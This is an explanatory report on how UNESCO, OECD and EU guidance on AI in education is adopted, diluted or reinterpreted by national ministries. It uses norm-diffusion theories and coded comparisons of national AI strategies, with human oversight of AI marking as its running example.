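# How global AI ethics guidance is translated and reinterpreted in national education systems

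## What the international guidance says and who issued it

International organisations have issued a small number of documents advising governments, schools and universities on how to use artificial intelligence in education. Most come from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that compares its members' economies and school systems; and the European Union, chiefly through its executive arm, the European Commission. National governments run school systems, or often states or provinces do in federal countries, so the guidance reaches classrooms only if a ministry, university or teacher adopts it. In the process, its deadline or budget may be dropped, or its meaning may change.

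A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct that people or organizations feel some obligation to follow, whether or not it is law. Soft law means rules or recommendations that an official body issues but no court or regulator can enforce. Guidance is a practical form of soft law, an official document that advises ministries, schools or universities on how to act. Guidance does not always reflect a norm, since a ministry can publish advice that nobody feels bound by. Teachers can also hold firmly to a norm that no ministry has written down, such as the view that software should not decide who passes.

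The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026) defines generative AI, the subject of most guidance since 2023, roughly as software that produces text, images, code or music in response to a request, after training on very large datasets. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made it familiar. The Commission points out that schools already had AI programs that adapt exercises to a pupil's results, mark answers automatically or identify pupils at risk of dropping out. Guidance from before 2023 was mostly written with these older programs in mind, which may be why the early texts are so calm.

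### What a ministry can do with a clause

When officials write a national text, they can adopt, dilute, reinterpret or omit each clause of the international one. For example, UNESCO's *Beijing Consensus on artificial intelligence and education* (2019) asks governments to build programmes that prepare teachers to work in classrooms with a lot of AI, and officials could treat this request in any of these four ways.

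Adoption means that the national text keeps both the wording and the duty, as when a ministry commits to preparing its teachers for AI and gives a particular office the job. Dilution keeps the wording but drops the duty, the deadline, the money or the person responsible. For example, the ministry agrees that teachers need preparation but leaves schools to arrange it if they can. Reinterpretation keeps the term but changes its meaning or purpose, so that preparing teachers for AI becomes a course on how to operate the state's own learning platform. Omission means that the national text leaves the subject out, as when a ministry's document covers pupils, software and data but not teacher training.

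The documents do not fit these categories neatly. Soft law often imposes little obligation, so a ministry that copies a weak clause word for word has, on this definition, adopted it faithfully while committing itself to almost nothing. Anyone who compares national texts with international ones therefore has to check first how much the international issuer asked for.

### The documents, from 2019 to 2026

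The Beijing Consensus came out of a conference that UNESCO and the Chinese government held in May 2019, attended by 50 ministers and vice-ministers and around 500 other representatives of states, UN agencies, universities, civil society and companies. Its recommendations are extensive but have no legal force. The participants also worded them cautiously, recommending that governments "consider implementing" the listed actions in line with their own laws, policies and practices.

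Within that loose frame, the participants made fairly concrete demands. They said that humans should control AI, that machines cannot displace teachers, and that governments should develop comprehensive laws to protect learners' data. They also wanted AI for adaptive learning and for large-scale and remote assessment, and they wanted universities to produce a "massive pool" of local AI professionals. Ministries can therefore quote UNESCO's text accurately whether they want to shield pupils from AI or train them as engineers. Finally, the participants invited UNESCO's Director-General to develop guidelines for policy-makers, and UNESCO's later documents on schools grew out of that invitation.

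Four days after the Beijing conference closed, OECD ministers adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which contains what most people call the OECD AI Principles. Interoperable Europe's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a page on a European Commission portal, describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. According to the page, G20 leaders a month later welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation, which carried the ideas to governments outside the OECD, including China's. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and ministers adopted the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the following May.

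An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment that the governments signing up to it are expected to try to carry out, as JD Supra's *AI Watch* explains. The OECD's (2024) report on how governments had implemented its AI recommendation lists ten principles, five of which are recommendations to governments. According to the summary *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, AI should be inclusive, transparent, robust and accountable, and governments should invest in research, build digital infrastructure and manage changes in the labour market. The principles treat education as a way to give workers and citizens the skills to use AI, and are not specifically about schools.

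UNESCO issued two documents in 2021 with different formal status. Member states adopted one of them, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, in November. No court can enforce it, but UNESCO's constitution obliges members to submit every such recommendation to their own authorities and to report on what they did about it. The Recommendation covers AI in general. In its education chapter, the states agreed that they should provide the public with AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and judgement a person needs to use AI and to question it. They also agreed on strict requirements for any system that monitors learners, assesses their abilities or predicts their behaviour.

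The other document, UNESCO's *AI and education*, is a handbook for policy-makers that grew out of the Beijing Consensus. It explains what AI is and recommends setting a vision for the whole school system, planning across ministries, and running and evaluating pilots before expanding them. UNESCO's member states did not vote on it. The handbooks cover schools in far more detail than the recommendations do but have less political weight, and a ministry that wants to ignore a clause can point this out.

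The European Commission published its ethical guidelines for educators in 2022, written by an expert group it had convened. It launched a revised edition on 5 March 2026, together with guidelines on disinformation, digital content and informatics teaching, according to *European Commission publishes new Digital Education Guidelines* (2026) from ETUCE, the European teachers' union federation. The Commission gives two reasons for the new edition: the spread of generative AI among teachers and learners, and the EU's AI Act of 2024, which is binding law. Most of the advice consists of questions for teachers and school leaders to ask themselves before using a tool, with scenarios for staff meetings.

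The Commission says the guidelines are non-binding and offer no guidance on enforcing the Act, but several pages cover what the Act and the EU's data protection law require of schools. Head teachers therefore have to work out which sentences describe legal duties and which are only advice. In the foreword, Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, describes teachers as "ethical guardians for their students", though the guidelines give them no new powers.

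### UNESCO's seven steps

UNESCO's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* came out in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT and four months after UNESCO had brought education ministers together for a first roundtable on the subject. Like the 2021 handbook it is soft law without a vote behind it. The core is a list of seven steps for governments, which The Silo's *Seven Steps For Countries To Regulate Generative AI In Education* brought to a general readership at the time:

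1. Endorse an international or regional data protection regime, or write a national one.
2. Adopt or revise a government-wide strategy on AI, and fund it.
3. Settle and implement specific regulations on the ethics of AI.
4. Adjust or enforce copyright law so that it covers AI-generated content.
5. Draw up a regulatory framework for generative AI in particular.
6. Build people's capacity to use generative AI properly in education and research.
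7. Reflect on what generative AI means for education and research in the long run.

An education ministry can take few of UNESCO's steps on its own. Other departments usually handle data protection and copyright, and a government-wide strategy needs the whole government. Only step six is clearly within a school system's control, and nobody could check whether a country has taken step seven. So when a national school guideline doesn't mention copyright, the ministry may have rejected UNESCO's advice, or it may have no authority over copyright. A researcher who codes the gap as an omission can't tell from the text which is true.

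UNESCO also addressed the companies that provide these tools, and it proposed a minimum age. The age clause changed in summaries before any ministry adapted it. In the guidance itself, the limit of at least 13 applies to children who converse with a chatbot without an adult. The launch text on the GCED Clearinghouse, a UNESCO-backed site for citizenship education, gives an age limit of 13 for using AI tools in the classroom. That is a different rule, since a twelve-year-old in a classroom normally has a teacher in the room. Cedefop's *Guidance for generative AI in education and research*, a summary by the EU's agency for vocational training, mentions governments "considering an age limit" but gives no number. Officials working from different versions could therefore write different policies and cite UNESCO for each.

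In spring 2026, about two and a half years after UNESCO published the guidance, the organisation's magazine, The UNESCO Courier (2026), was still presenting it, along with the 2021 ethical principles, as evidence of UNESCO's pioneering role.

### Frameworks for what pupils should know

UNESCO had previously advised governments, but in 2024 it published two voluntary frameworks describing the AI competencies that students and teachers should have. The student framework lists twelve competencies, grouped under a human-centred mindset, ethics, techniques and system design. The teacher framework lists fifteen and adds AI in teaching and in professional learning. Curriculum writers can use these competencies directly, which they cannot do with the seven steps.

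The OECD and the European Commission then produced a framework of their own, with the non-profit CodeAI (formerly Code.org) managing the project. They released a draft in May 2025 and the final version, *Empowering learners for the age of AI*, on 18 June 2026. MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, counted 22 competences in the draft, in four domains, the fourth of which was "designing AI". The final version has 19, according to the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, and pupils now learn to engage with, create with, manage and "shape" AI. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries gave feedback on the draft. Many of them wanted more on pupils' wellbeing, and the final text has more about when not to use AI.

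*Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the German edition of the OECD and European Union's framework, states that the framework is non-binding and that its issuers expect and recommend that users adapt it. The framework differs from the other documents in its link to PISA, the OECD's international assessment of fifteen-year-olds. It is contributing to the design of the 2029 round, which will measure media and AI literacy for the first time. Nobody can fine a ministry for ignoring the framework, but the OECD will publish the scores, and governments have sometimes rewritten curricula after a bad PISA result. Apart from the AI Act, no other document in this group carries anything closer to a penalty.

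### Where the issuers differ

Broadly, UNESCO bases its guidance on human rights, the OECD on skills and economic benefit as well as values, and the EU on risk and legal duty. The Beijing participants invoked the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The OECD says it aims to foster innovation and trust in AI while ensuring respect for human rights and democratic values. In its education work, it tends to ask whether a tool improves learning. Karlstad University's *OECD Digital Education Outlook 2026*, for example, quotes the OECD's finding that pupils who hand tasks to generative AI without teaching guidance perform better but learn nothing more. The EU sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do and sets stricter rules for riskier ones.

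An issuer's mandate is only a rough guide to how it defines AI literacy. UNESCO's Beijing text defined it as a set of skills for "effective human–machine collaboration". The EU's AI Act defines it as what providers, users and affected people need to make informed use of AI and recognise its possible harms. The joint framework from the European Commission and the OECD defines it as the knowledge, skills and attitudes "required to thrive in a world influenced by AI". UNESCO has the strongest human rights mandate of these bodies, yet its Beijing definition was the most economic of the three. Its members include governments with very different plans for AI, and a text they can all accept will contain some of each plan. *Artificial intelligence as a site of global educational governance* (Scapin, 2026), summarising a journal article on UNESCO, describes the same pull between human rights principles,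 member states' priorities and the influence of large technology companies.

The most systematic comparison of the issuers comes from Chumachenko, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues, in *Governing AI in Education*. They collected public documents from seven issuers, dating from 2018 to September 2025, and coded each one against ten policy dimensions that they had fixed in advance, among them data governance, assessment, teacher capacity and monitoring. Part of their result looks like this:

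| Issuer | Legal force | Leading aim | Treatment of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Soft-law guidance | Human-centred use, equity, linguistic diversity | Non-binding safeguards |
| OECD | Non-binding analysis | Trustworthy use, policy informed by evidence | Survey of national measures and their gaps |
| UNICEF | Soft-law guidance | Children's rights | Warnings about profiling and bias |
| Council of Europe | Binding treaty | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Safeguards and redress |
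| EU (AI Act) | Binding regulation | Fundamental rights | Outright bans, strict duties for high-risk uses |
| World Bank | Non-binding briefs | Readiness and equity | Notes on risks in projects |
| Standards bodies | Voluntary standards | Putting governance principles into practice | Procedures for finding and treating risks |

Chumachenko and colleagues conclude that the issuers have converged on human-centred, rights-based aims, and that their instruments now form layers: guidance for schools, binding law above it, and technical standards that turn both into routines an auditor can check. This account is useful, but it depends on which documents represent each issuer. It represents the EU only by the AI Act and omits the Commission's non-binding guidelines, which teachers are more likely to read, so the EU's approach looks stricter than it does to school staff. For the OECD, it relies mainly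 on analytical reports rather than the Principles that governments formally signed, which makes the OECD's guidance look weaker than it is.

The comparison also quickly became outdated. CADE's *UNICEF updates guidance on AI and children amid rapid technological change* reports that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, updated its guidance in December 2025. The joint AI literacy framework and the Commission's new edition both came out after that. The AI Act's clause on AI literacy has changed too. The European think tank interface describes an amendment that leaves organisations to decide which measures suit their staff and to justify the choice.

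The convergence is probably real, but the seven bodies did not reach it separately. Their drafters read each other's work, and some worked on more than one document. The joint framework's definition of AI literacy draws on the AI Act, the OECD and UNESCO. Lidija Kralj, a Croatian specialist in AI and data education, sat on that framework's expert group and on the steering group for the Commission's 2026 guidelines. Stéphan Vincent-Lancrin, an OECD analyst, belonged to the group behind the 2022 edition of those guidelines. When a ministry finds the same phrase in three international documents, the phrase may reflect a single idea shared by a few dozen people.

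International guidance is least consistent on how to check whether countries follow it. Chumachenko and colleagues found few education-specific indicators that governments could use to monitor the effects of AI in their schools, and too little practical support for poorer school systems. PISA 2029 will measure what fifteen-year-olds know about AI, but not whether their education ministries carried out any of the guidance they had endorsed.

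## Theories of how norms move between countries

No law obliges education ministries to act on UNESCO's or the OECD's guidance, so researchers need another way to explain why some do. The main explanations come from political scientists, sociologists and education scholars who studied older norms, such as votes for women and the ban on land mines. These explanations overlap a good deal, so this section compares them by applying each to the same requirement, that a human must oversee the decisions AI makes about pupils. If software marks an essay or flags a pupil as likely to drop out, someone must check the result and have the time and authority to change it. The 2019 Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence and Education includes a similar requirement, that humans should control AI, but doesn't specify who should do so.

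### Persuasion and the tipping point

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a three-stage life cycle of norms. First, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views about how others ought to behave, use an organisation as a platform to try to persuade an initial group of governments. One example is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medics as spoils of war. Once enough governments adopt the norm, the rest follow in a cascade, often without a domestic campaign, because their leaders want to belong among respectable states, look legitimate to their own citizens and think well of themselves. Finally, people internalise the norm and stop arguing about it, which is why few politicians today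 would question women's right to vote.

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put the tipping point for a norm at about a third of all states. Women's suffrage fits this pattern. Campaigners needed more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to win over the first twenty countries, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. The ban on land mines spread much faster. Around 60 governments supported it by May 1997, and 124 had backed the treaty by December. It also matters which states join, and support from France and Britain counted for more than support from a country without land mines because both produced them.

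In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a ministry's response to a demand for human oversight depends on when it receives the demand. Early on, it will act only under domestic pressure, perhaps from a teachers' union or the parents of a child who lost a university place to an automated mark. Later it will adopt the rule because neighbouring countries have. Eventually trainee teachers will learn to check the software's marks routinely, and nobody will need a policy. The vagueness of the demand should slow this process, since Finnemore and Sikkink report an argument that clear and specific norms are more likely to be effective. They also report that norms spread well between countries when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people or legal equality of opportunity, so a campaigner would probably do better to talk about biased marks than about "oversight".

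Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, at which about a third of states have adopted a norm, is hard to apply here because UNESCO's member states adopted the 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics together. Its principles formally passed the one-third mark that day, before anyone had persuaded governments one by one. A more useful count would include only the states that have written human oversight into their own rules. Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest looking at how states justify breaking a norm. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them. By the same reasoning, if a ministry lets software grade exams unchecked and feels it must justify this, that is evidence that a norm of human oversight exists.

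### Copying without carrying out

Countries with very different incomes and traditions have remarkably similar ministries, constitutions and school systems. In the sociology paper *World Society and the Nation-State*, Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) argue that this is because governments follow a shared model of what a proper modern state does. They imagine explorers finding an unknown society on an island. They expect it would soon have the usual ministries, a seat at the United Nations, standard economic statistics and modern schools, and that an outsider could predict this without knowing anything about the islanders.

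Their evidence includes women's enrolment in universities, which grew quickly everywhere at about the same time, although explanations based on national wealth or religion would have predicted large differences between countries. They also cite UNESCO, whose statisticians chose in the 1950s to report school enrolments in blocks of six, three and three years, solely to make countries' figures comparable. Many countries later organised their schools that way, generally without checking whether the arrangement suited them.

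International bodies and professional experts set out how a modern state should act, and governments follow because their standing as modern states depends on it. Outside experts help governments that struggle to do so. If a government holds back, its own citizens and associations tend to demand that it conform. The result is often decoupling, a gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does, because a government can create an education ministry far more easily than it can build schools. Meyer and colleagues describe how officials who cannot make new structures work turn to planning, and how those who cannot plan put the principle in a constitution or a statement of values instead. This makes people cynical, but it mainly leads to more planning.

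A ministry in this position would quickly take up human oversight, in words close to UNESCO's, whether or not its schools used any AI. A rich system might then appoint and train reviewers, while a poorer one might publish a plan to appoint them, and the poorest might only mention oversight in a foreword. Even in the rich system, a teacher with 180 essays to return by Monday may approve every AI-generated mark without checking it. A researcher who only compared documents would count that case as adoption, because decoupling, unlike dilution, is visible only in schools.

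In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) ask why organisations in the same field become more alike even as the people running them try to change them. They distinguish three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on for money or legal permission. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes through professions, whose members have similar training and know one another.

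Three ministries could put the same oversight clause into their national guidelines for different reasons. One may need a donor's money, another may be unsure how to respond to ChatGPT and borrow its neighbour's text, and a third may have an adviser who sat on an international expert group. Two ministries may also reach the same clause separately because they bought the same software. Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many researchers treated similarity as the cause of diffusion, when it is only one possible result.

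### Remaking the norm at home

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Acharya describes localization, in which local actors rebuild a foreign norm to fit beliefs and practices they already hold. He objects that scholars of norms tend to treat foreign campaigners as teachers and local beliefs as obstacles. He takes the concept of localization from historians of Southeast Asia. Rulers there sought out Hindu ideas about kingship because these raised their own authority, and they left out whatever might unsettle the existing order. Thai shrines placed Buddhist deities alongside local spirits.

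Norm localization begins with resistance, because officials doubt that the foreign norm is useful or fear that it will undermine existing practices. Some of them then come to see it as a way to strengthen their own institutions and present it to colleagues that way. These insiders need credibility, and will fail if they look like agents of foreign interests. They graft the norm onto an existing rule and prune the parts that don't fit. Lastly, they build new instruments on the adapted norm, and the local practice may gain prestige abroad through its link with the foreign idea.

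Acharya tests this on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which faced two outside proposals in the 1990s. The first, which drew on a European Cold War idea, was to hold regular security talks that included outside powers. ASEAN reshaped it and built a new security institution for the wider region on its own model. The second was to loosen the rule against members interfering in each other's internal affairs. That rule was central to ASEAN's identity, and the attempt produced only some weak policy instruments.

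A ministry localizing human oversight would look for an existing practice to attach it to. Where teachers have always been responsible for the marks they give, officials could graft oversight onto that duty by requiring teachers to sign off whatever the software suggests. They would probably prune a pupil's right to appeal if schools there are not used to appeals. Two countries could therefore both require "human oversight" but assign it to different people. Acharya would expect less reshaping where the local rule had already lost credibility, for example after a marking scandal. The foreign norm can then replace it outright.

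The anthropologist Sally Merry reached a related view by following the UN convention on discrimination against women from international negotiations to local activists. *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch, 2017) summarises her argument that a law copied from a treaty changes little until people who move between the two settings remake it "in the vernacular". Merry calls this vernacularization, and she holds that the core of the norm, in her case equality and individual rights, has to survive it. For AI in schools, the go-between might be a union officer who returns from a UNESCO meeting and tells colleagues that oversight means they may overrule an AI system without getting into trouble. The core that has to survive here is the teachers' power to overrule the system.

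Foreign promoters of norms also change what they ask for in response to arguments inside a country. Zimmermann's *Global Norms with a Local Face* (2017) found this in Guatemala, where outside organisations were promoting children's rights, public access to information and an international commission against impunity. It also found that the more precise a global norm is, the less room there is to translate it. This applies directly to oversight, since a ministry has a great deal of room to interpret "a human must oversee" but would have very little with "a named teacher must read every essay the software fails".

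Zimmermann and her co-authors criticise Merry for treating translation as a one-way process that leaves the international norm unchanged. In their counterexample, Brazil and other states pressed for exceptions to drug patents to get cheap AIDS medicines, and the international reading of patent rules shifted as a result. *Circular Dynamics of International Norms and Institutions* (2025) also argues that local versions of norms often spread to other countries as well as into international texts. If so, a ministry's workable definition of oversight could appear in a neighbouring country's guideline or in UNESCO's next one.

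### Citing abroad to win at home

Gita Steiner-Khamsi, who studies comparative education at Columbia University's Teachers College, asks why a government needed a foreign model at a given moment, and she usually finds that a domestic debate had stalled. Citing a high-scoring country or an international organisation lets a minister appeal to an authority that looks impartial, and opponents can agree to the reform without conceding to each other. Officials then adapt the model, and the resulting policy may share little more than a name with the original.

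Finnemore and Sikkink noticed something similar among campaigners, who use international norms to strengthen a minority position at home. They think domestic politics matters much less once a norm is well established, whereas Steiner-Khamsi does not limit her argument to a norm's early stages.

Suppose a finance ministry wants software to mark national exams and the teachers' union objects. An education minister who sides with the union will cite UNESCO on human oversight and probably ignore its advice on copyright, which is not in dispute. In a country without such a dispute, officials might leave oversight out or include it without comment. The finance ministry can also find support in the Beijing text, because the participants wanted AI for large-scale assessment too.

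In a 2008 study of antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities, the political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden distinguished four mechanisms of policy diffusion. Governments learn from how a policy worked elsewhere, compete to avoid losing business to their neighbours, imitate a government they look up to, or give way to coercion from a more powerful one. Shipan and Volden found evidence of all four, and the effect of imitation faded soonest.

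Ministries have little evidence to learn from on human oversight, because there are few indicators of how AI policies affect schools. Competition might well lead a ministry to adopt a looser clause if it hopes to attract educational technology companies. A ministry that imitated a bigger neighbour would copy its wording, and one under coercion would adopt whatever a lender or a higher authority required. DiMaggio and Powell's list partly overlaps with these mechanisms but omits competition, because they thought the state and the professions had taken over from the marketplace as the main source of such change. Shipan and Volden's list omits the professions, which seems a real gap for guidance that a small circle of experts helped to write.

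### Is a changed norm a weaker one?

These scholars disagree mainly about whether a norm has taken hold or lost its force when a ministry narrows it, for example from "a human must oversee" to "the teacher signs the report". The answer affects how one reads nearly every national text on AI in schools.

The strongest argument that local adaptation weakens norms is that the people adapting them choose what to drop. The rulers Acharya describes kept the ideas that raised their authority and dropped those that threatened it. Human oversight is meant to restrain whoever runs the software, but in many school systems the ministry that chooses the software also writes the guideline, so one would expect the ministry to first drop the provisions that constrain it. Zimmermann and colleagues cite research on regional organisations that localized outside norms to ward off interference. Merry, who favours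 translation, also thinks a norm has to keep its core if it is to change who holds power over whom.

However, a norm that has stayed intact may be one that nobody has tried to use. The ministries that Meyer and colleagues describe copy norms faithfully but change little in practice. Acharya describes two campaigns against harmful customs. The one against foot-binding in China succeeded because Chinese reformers already wanted to raise women's status, while the one against female circumcision in Kenya in the 1930s failed because nationalists saw the practice as part of their identity. Neither campaign adapted its demand to local custom, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that to succeed, a foreign demand needs local people with their own reasons for wanting it. Officials and teachers who have argued over what oversight means in their schools are more likely to have such reasons than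 officials who copied a paragraph into a policy.

Zimmermann and colleagues offer a way to tell whether a dispute is likely to strengthen or weaken a norm. Disputes over how a norm applies usually strengthen it, because people take for granted that the norm holds and work out what it requires. For example, a ministry might debate whether a human must check every mark or only the failing ones. Disputes over whether the norm is valid can weaken or replace it, though they may also provoke others to defend it. An official who argues that human oversight makes marking worse, because software marks more fairly than tired teachers, is disputing the norm's validity.

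Distinguishing between two kinds of dispute works for open arguments, but ministries have little need to argue with soft law. They can drop the awkward words without comment, which is neither kind of dispute. For those cases, it seems better to ask whether the national version still requires someone to do something they would otherwise skip. A signature at the bottom of a report probably doesn't meet that test, but a rule that a teacher must read every essay given a failing grade by software would, even if no international document contains it.

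### Telling the accounts apart

Each account leads to something that researchers could look for in the case of human oversight.

| What researchers might find | Account it favours |
|---|---|
| Early adopters had unions or parents campaigning for oversight, and late adopters had no such pressure | Norm life cycle |
| Rich and poor systems publish near-identical clauses at about the same time, and the gap between text and classroom is widest in the poorest | World society |
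| The clause follows older national rules on who may mark or exclude a pupil, and schools apply it | Localization |
| National versions differ most where the international wording is loose, and some of their phrases appear in later international texts | Norm translation |
| Ministers cite UNESCO during a domestic dispute, mostly on one side of it, and stop once it is settled | Policy borrowing |

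Policy documents can only partly show which theory fits a case. Their dates and wording are easy to compare, but a clause that names the teacher as overseer fits localization if teachers do overrule the software and decoupling if they never do. Researchers have to observe classrooms to tell which applies. Evidence of borrowing is mostly in parliamentary debates and newspapers, which a comparison of guidelines leaves out.

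The timing of adoption can help distinguish the four mechanisms. Ring (2014), in *An Agent-Based Model of International Norm Diffusion*, used a computer simulation of international society to model coercion, competition, emulation (his word for imitation) and learning, and each produced a different pattern over time. In real data, coerced ministries might adopt oversight at about the same time, near a legal deadline, while imitators might adopt it soon after a prominent neighbour.

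The norm life cycle will be the hardest of these theories to rule out. Women's suffrage took about a century to spread, and the land-mine ban took far less time. The Beijing Consensus on AI and education dates only from 2019, so either a slow or a sudden spread of its guidance would still fit the theory.

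## How alike national policies have become, and how this is measured

Researchers who want to know whether international guidance shaped a national policy often have little evidence beyond the documents themselves. Some record which documents contain shared elements, such as a promise of human oversight. Others count the sources each document cites, or use software to find passages copied from one document into another. Because these methods measure different things, two ministries' policies can look almost identical on one measure and unrelated on another.

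None of the methods shows convergence from a single year's documents. Convergence means becoming more alike over time, and policies that are alike today may have been just as alike when governments first wrote them.

### Reading for shared elements

To code a set of documents, researchers draw up a list of elements, called a codebook, then read every document and mark whether each element appears. This makes hundreds of pages comparable but loses a lot of detail. A ministry that appoints an inspector to oversee grading software and a ministry that mentions oversight once in a foreword are coded the same way, so the results don't distinguish adopting a principle from diluting it.

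In *Education for AI, not AI for Education*, Schiff (2021) coded national AI strategies to find out what governments planned for education. Schiff started with 76 documents from public bodies and kept 24, one per country, totaling about 1,491 pages. The codebook had seven entries. Two recorded whether the strategy prioritized education and, for comparison, healthcare. The other five covered training AI experts, preparing the workforce, public AI literacy, AI for teaching and learning, and AI for school administration.

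In the strategies Schiff studied, governments overwhelmingly wanted education to supply AI experts and workers ready for AI, and said very little about using AI to teach. Schiff had also planned to code discussion of the ethics of AI in education, but found too little of it to justify a category. Schiff doubts this is only because education ministries cover such topics in their own documents, since health ministries publish their own plans too and the strategies still gave healthcare more attention. Schiff coded the texts alone and used only those available in English, but the difference in attention was so large that a second coder would probably have found it too.

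Schiff suggested that policymakers may never have heard of AI teaching tools, which few people outside computer science had used. That changed after ChatGPT came out. Of the 18 countries and jurisdictions on which the OECD had comparable information by early 2024, nine had published non-binding guidance on generative AI in education, and none had a specific regulation. *Examples of country strategies and frameworks on generative AI in education* (2026), an annex to the OECD's 2026 Digital Education Outlook, covers a 2025 survey answered by 23 European countries. Ten reported that their existing or planned strategies addressed generative AI, and nine were developing or planning guidance or policies on its use in education.

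According to the annex, this guidance typically covers ethical use, academic integrity, data protection and the responsibilities of teachers and students. Schiff found little about ethics in 2021, but it is now a standard topic. However, governments reported the survey figures themselves, and the figures count planned strategies the same as published ones.

Most of the change seems to have come through separate education documents. The Council of Europe's expert group on AI and education surveyed member states and found that most respondents had a general AI policy or were working on one. The group urged them to write education-specific policies instead of relying on the general ones.

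### What 74 national strategies have in common

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded a much larger set. They looked for national AI strategies in 205 countries, including some that are not members of the United Nations, and found 95. Of these, 74 were publicly accessible and in English, and they were published between 2017 and 2025. The sample also includes three regional strategies, from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic region. Because Faveri and Bhasin excluded documents about a single sector, it contains no school guidelines, only the general plans that education ministries work under.

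The researchers built the codebook from the strategies themselves. They read all of them for recurring patterns and sorted these into goals (what a strategy aims to achieve), approaches (how it will get there) and principles (the values it should respect). They then reread every strategy against the finished list, copied the passage supporting each match into a spreadsheet, and coded each item as one if present and zero if absent. Spain's 2024 strategy, for example, scored a one for supporting national AI research, partly because it mentions new university degrees in AI.

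| Element | Type | Strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Human dignity | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Diversity and inclusion | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Public consultation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
| Legislation and regulation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
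| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

Nearly every government promises to fund research and use AI ethically. Fewer than a third make human rights a goal, although UNESCO and the other international issuers largely agree on rights-based aims. The figure of 23 probably understates how many governments mention rights at all, since the codebook has a separate entry for rights as an ethical principle.

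Faveri and Bhasin describe this pattern as divergence within convergence, meaning that governments agree on broad language but differ on the commitments that would give it substance. They warn that the result could be "ethics washing", the use of ethical language without follow-through. The worry is reasonable, but coding only whether a policy mentions a principle can't confirm it. One government may leave human dignity out of its AI strategy because its constitution already protects it, while another may mention dignity in passing and do nothing about it.

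Strategies can also be alike in leaving out the same goal, so a low count does not necessarily mean disagreement. Only 15 strategies make national security a goal, and 59 do not. Two strategies picked at random would match on national security about two times in three, mostly because neither mentions it. They would match on human rights about 57% of the time, and on research 92% of the time. The strategies therefore differ more on human rights than on national security, even though more of them mention human rights.

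The evidence that strategies are becoming more alike is weaker. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that convergence sped up after 2020, but they plotted how many strategies contained each element each year, and those totals depend heavily on how many were published. There were three in 2017, 18 in 2019 and 12 in 2024. They acknowledge this problem but say percentages would not solve it, because in a year with three strategies a single document moves the result by a third. They also counted updated strategies as separate documents, which gives more weight to countries that revise their plans.

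The restriction to English affects some regions more than others. The paper reports that 11 strategies were excluded because of language, but its appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as being in another language. Those 20 include six of the eight Spanish-speaking Latin American countries listed as having an accessible strategy, so the sample barely covers that region.

Faveri and Bhasin also compared each region's members with the regional strategy. African Union members matched theirs most closely on goals, approaches and principles, and only two of their national goals were missing from the continental text. EU members agreed with the European Commission on economic aims and regulation, but many gave less weight to diversity and inclusion. EU members also mentioned human rights and national security as goals more often than the Commission did. The Nordic and Baltic countries shared their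 region's ethical and democratic values but pursued many goals that the regional strategy doesn't contain.

Faveri and Bhasin suggest that African governments with little AI policy capacity may have used the continental strategy as a template. World society scholars would expect something similar, but when policies match this closely, they would also expect practice to differ considerably from policy. Comparing texts cannot detect this gap, which they call decoupling.

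The template explanation, though, depends on which document came first. For the EU, the regional strategy in this study is the Commission's 2025 action plan, and Faveri and Bhasin describe Ireland's 2024 strategy as mirroring the Commission's ambition to lead in AI. Ireland can't have copied a plan published a year later. Both texts may draw on the Commission's 2018 plan, or the national strategies may have influenced the regional one.

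The codebook also seems to support Schiff's finding. All its education entries are about teaching people AI, for example by funding courses, changing syllabuses or training specialists, and none is about using AI to teach. Because the entries come from the strategies, governments' general plans probably still treat education mainly as a source of skills. But Faveri and Bhasin may have recorded classroom uses under a broader heading, such as AI in the public sector.

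### Whose work governments cite

Citations are easier to count than ideas, and they show which sources officials chose to name. A common way to compare two lists of sources is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of sources on both lists by the total number of distinct sources. Suppose one ministry's guideline cites 20 sources, another's cites 15, and 5 appear in both. Together they cite 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 distinct sources, so the similarity is 5/30, or about 0.17. The score is 0 if the lists share nothing and 1 if they are identical.

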